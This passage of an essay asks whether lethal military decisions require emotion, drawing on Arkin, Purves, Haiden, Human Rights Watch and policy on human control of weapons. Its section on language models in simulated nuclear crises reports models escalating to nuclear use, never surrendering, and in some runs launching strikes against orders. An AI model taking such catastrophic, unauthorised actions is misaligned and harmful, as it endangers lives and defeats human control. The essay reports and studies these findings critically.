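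This leaves room for mercy, but it doesn't show that the decision-maker has to feel mercy. An agent that could think but not feel could spare the naked soldier because he was no threat to anybody at that moment. And if soldiers never have a duty to kill, an army wouldn't neglect any duty to kill by using even a simple weapon that held its fire in every doubtful case, though it might find the weapon militarily useless.

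Human Rights Watch also pointed out that even hardened troops may refuse to fire on their own people, whereas a dictator with robots wouldn't have to worry about that. The problem is the robots' obedience more than their lack of feeling. A real moral agent would refuse to massacre protesters even if it felt nothing, so the dictator wouldn't want one. He would also benefit from having fewer independent decision-makers, because each soldier in an army of ten thousand could refuse, while ten thousand copies of one program will probably all obey or all refuse, like the twelve copies of an artificial juror.

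Compassion is a weaker protection when soldiers can't see the people they kill. Human Rights Watch cites drone operators who compare their work to a video game because they feel detached from the killing. If an autonomous weapon replaced one of those operators, the people below would lose less protection than the child with the gun would.

### Anger and the soldiers in Iraq

The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already made the opposite case in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argues that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, because a robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself and wouldn't seek revenge for a dead friend.

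Arkin also thinks machines could avoid a mistake that people make under stress, fitting new information to what they already expect. He mentions the *USS Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 civilians. Unlike Petrov, the ship's crew believed in a threat that wasn't real. Human Rights Watch reports the US Defense Department's finding that stress may have played a significant role in the disaster.

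For evidence about ordinary soldiers, Arkin cites a 2006 US Army mental-health survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property when it wasn't necessary. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% of the whole group thought all civilians should be treated as insurgents. If a member of their unit injured or killed an innocent civilian, 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report it. Those who were very angry were about twice as likely to have mistreated civilians as those who weren't.

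The last finding supports Arkin most directly, but it doesn't prove that anger caused the mistreatment. Soldiers who had seen the worst fighting may have been angrier and also more often in situations where mistreatment happens. Few soldiers were willing to report a comrade, which suggests that another feeling, loyalty, can also harm civilians. Arkin hopes that robots serving alongside soldiers would report what they saw.

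The survey can't measure how often compassion saved someone. A civilian beaten by a soldier can complain, but nobody records it when a soldier decides not to shoot a frightened man at a checkpoint. Arkin compares the machines he hopes to build with frightened or angry soldiers, while Human Rights Watch compares crude machines with soldiers showing mercy.

Arkin's own design includes a module that, as Misselhorn explains, would permit an attack only if it met conditions such as sparing civilians and causing no unnecessary suffering. Any one person could stop the machine from killing, but overriding its assessment against an attack would require a second person's authorisation. In *An Ethical Adaptor* (2009), Arkin and Patrick Ulam add a number representing guilt, which rises when the machine causes more harm than predicted. If it gets high enough, the machine can no longer use some or all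 of its weapons. This gives the machine something like Williams's reluctance without any feeling.

Such a machine would still have to understand what was happening. Human Rights Watch imagines a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once and must work out whether the man on the ground is badly hurt, slightly hurt or pretending. Compassion might make a human guard hesitate before shooting him again, but the guard also needs to interpret his posture and what he is doing with his hands. If the robot can't do that, the restrictions in its ethics module won't protect him.

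### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that something would be wrong with autonomous weapons even if they never hit the wrong target. They first doubt, much as Véliz does, that programmers could reduce moral judgement to rules. But in their more distinctive argument, they grant that a machine might make all the same choices as a good soldier.

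Purves and his co-authors imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnic group. When a country populated mainly by that group invades his own, he eagerly joins the army. He kills only enemy combatants and obeys the laws of war, but out of hatred. They also imagine a sociopath who gets no pleasure from killing but doesn't count the harm he does as a reason against it. Most of us would rather send a soldier who killed reluctantly, because he had to defend his country. They conclude that it matters whether those who kill in war do so for the right reasons. In their view, an autonomous weapon can't kill for the right reasons because it can't act for reasons at all.

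We may dislike sending the racist partly because we doubt that he will keep obeying the law, especially when he is alone with a prisoner from the group he hates. Even though we are meant to assume that he will behave well, it is hard to keep this worry from affecting our reaction. The sociopath is a better comparison with a machine, though we may also expect him to stop behaving well once it no longer suits him.

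Another difficulty is that a landmine doesn't act for the right reasons either, yet nobody objects to it on that ground, because the soldier who laid it had his own reasons. Purves and his co-authors can answer that an autonomous weapon makes a choice that nobody made in advance. A commander may have good reasons to send it into a valley but no reason to kill the particular man it finds there.

Even so, their argument gives a reason to prefer a conscientious soldier only when other things are equal. If the machine would kill two fewer civilians, the families of those two would not care that it had failed to act for the right reasons. If Semler is right, engineers could in principle build an unfeeling agent that acted for moral reasons, and this objection wouldn't apply to it. Purves and his co-authors would probably deny that this is possible, since they think moral judgement has a felt quality.

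### Does a machine violate the dignity of the person it kills?

Many opponents of autonomous weapons say that a machine violates people's dignity when it decides to kill them, however accurate it is. The lawyer Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, thought that a person must consider and approve each killing because machines don't understand the importance of life. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz say the problem is how the weapon chooses its targets, because it reduces a person to data and doesn't recognize that he has his own point of view.

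Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, argues that these critics are really objecting to the weapons' lack of consciousness. A sophisticated weapon could take human life into account, and might do more to protect it than an exhausted soldier would. Haiden thinks that if Heyns would still object to that weapon, it must be because the weapon can't appreciate what it is taking away.

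That would be an argument for a conscious decision-maker, but not necessarily one with emotions. Chalmers's Vulcan knows what it is like to have a point of view, and she could recognise that her enemy has one too. If she could kill him and still respect his dignity, the objection doesn't depend on the killer feeling sorry for him. If she couldn't, Haiden's interpretation leaves out part of what the critics want.

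Haiden also argues that killing by a non-conscious system doesn't necessarily violate dignity. One worry is that people who can kill at the push of a button will come to think of their enemies as vermin. Haiden replies that this might happen but doesn't have to, and that we could guard against it by counting the dead and making those who launch the weapons justify what they did.

Another worry is that nobody can plead with a machine. Haiden answers that engineers could build one that stops attacking people who throw down their weapons, and that surrendering to it might be safer than surrendering to soldiers who could torture their prisoners. This is a good answer for someone who surrenders, since he has a right to be spared and shouldn't need anyone's pity. It helps the naked soldier less, because he hasn't surrendered and depends on his enemy choosing not to kill him when the law allows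 it.

Haiden takes more seriously the idea that sending a machine to kill someone expresses disrespect. He compares it to a newspaper sending a critic with no appreciation of music to review a pianist. The critic does her best, but the pianist might reasonably feel insulted. Haiden thinks whether the choice is disrespectful depends on how we interpret it, because the pianist might also be glad of a well-read critic who could help his career.

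Whether there is an insult also seems to depend on who else the newspaper could have sent. If a music lover was available and the newspaper didn't bother to send her, the insult is clear. An army that used machines because it couldn't be bothered to consider whom it killed would be similarly disrespectful. But if it used them because they killed fewer bystanders, sending soldiers instead would hardly show more respect for the people living there.

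A ruling that Haiden mentions also shows that dignity usually limits which actions are allowed, whoever decides on them. Germany's constitutional court held that the armed forces may not shoot down a passenger plane that terrorists are using as a weapon, because that would use the passengers as a means of saving others. By that reasoning, a pilot who felt grief while firing would violate the passengers' dignity as much as a machine would.

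### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. None of the models ever surrendered. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in about 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear war was much rarer.

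Rongwu Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with twelve models for *Nuclear Deployed*. Some models took catastrophic actions, such as launching a nuclear strike, without encouragement, and some did so against orders. Better reasoning often made catastrophic actions more likely, which is a reason to doubt that intelligence will restrain machines that lack feeling.

Payne's results suggest that the models' decisions to launch depended a great deal on things other than a lack of horror. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end and became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. The deadline presumably didn't change how much it felt. The models also behaved differently from one another, though there is no particular reason to think that one of them feels more than the rest.

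To learn what feeling contributes, we would need to compare the models with people playing the same game. In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups largely agreed in their overall approach but differed in many of the actions they chose. Telling the models that they were simulating pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This suggests that the models were poor at imagining how people's feelings affect their decisions, which is a failure of cognitive empathy.

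Even human players don't show what they would do in a real crisis. A reader of Wellerstein's essay, citing the historian Peter Hennessy, recalls that the British minister Denis Healey ordered nuclear retaliation more than once during exercises because they were meant to test the system. Healey later said he would not have done it in reality, even after an attack on Britain. A language model may also treat a simulated crisis as a story or a game to win, and the books it learned from contain many crises that end in war.

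The simulations can show that a particular model is dangerous under particular instructions, and that a small change in those instructions can change its behavior. Either finding is a good reason to keep it away from real weapons. But we can't learn from them how often the model would launch in a real crisis, or whether an agent that understood the deaths but felt nothing would behave the same way. Newer models have replaced all three models Payne tested, and they may behave differently.

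### Human control in weapons talks and nuclear policy

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively cruel. They held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, and by its mid-point 98 states supported legally binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

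News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the states at the conference gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Decisions required the agreement of every state, and ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of binding rules.

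The International Committee of the Red Cross was disappointed (ICRC (2026)

 regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules). It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and limits on the rest. A News quotes it as saying that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN vote the month before.

Very little of this argument is about feeling. Before the conference, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), which Human Rights Watch issued with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, listed dangers such as unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and a loss of accountability. The list doesn't mention the soldier's compassion, which had its own section in 2012. The Red Cross warned, in the statement that ABC Color quotes, that AI systems can act beyond the control of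 the people who develop, test or use them. Days later, its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

The Red Cross also says that life-or-death decisions should never be left to machines. This objection is closer to the argument from dignity, because it would apply even to a machine that never made mistakes. But the Red Cross calls for a human decision without saying that the human must feel anything.

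Requiring human control has practical advantages over requiring compassion. Inspectors can check whether an operator had the information and time to stop an attack, but not whether she felt sorry for the people on her screen. Governments that disagree about the value of emotion in war can still agree that someone should be able to switch the weapon off.

In 2022, the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made comparable promises. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements rather than a treaty, and Russia did not join any of them.

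Human control can mean control by one person. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, an American president formally needs nobody's approval to order a nuclear launch. Advisers and commanders may try to dissuade the president, but not even the defense secretary has to confirm the order. A requirement for human control would therefore be met even if the president followed a machine's recommendation after thirty seconds' thought and felt nothing about it.

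If a second official had to agree to a launch, she might show the reluctance Fisher wanted, and no one would have to kill George. She might refuse because she couldn't bear the thought of the deaths, or because, like Petrov, she didn't believe the warning.
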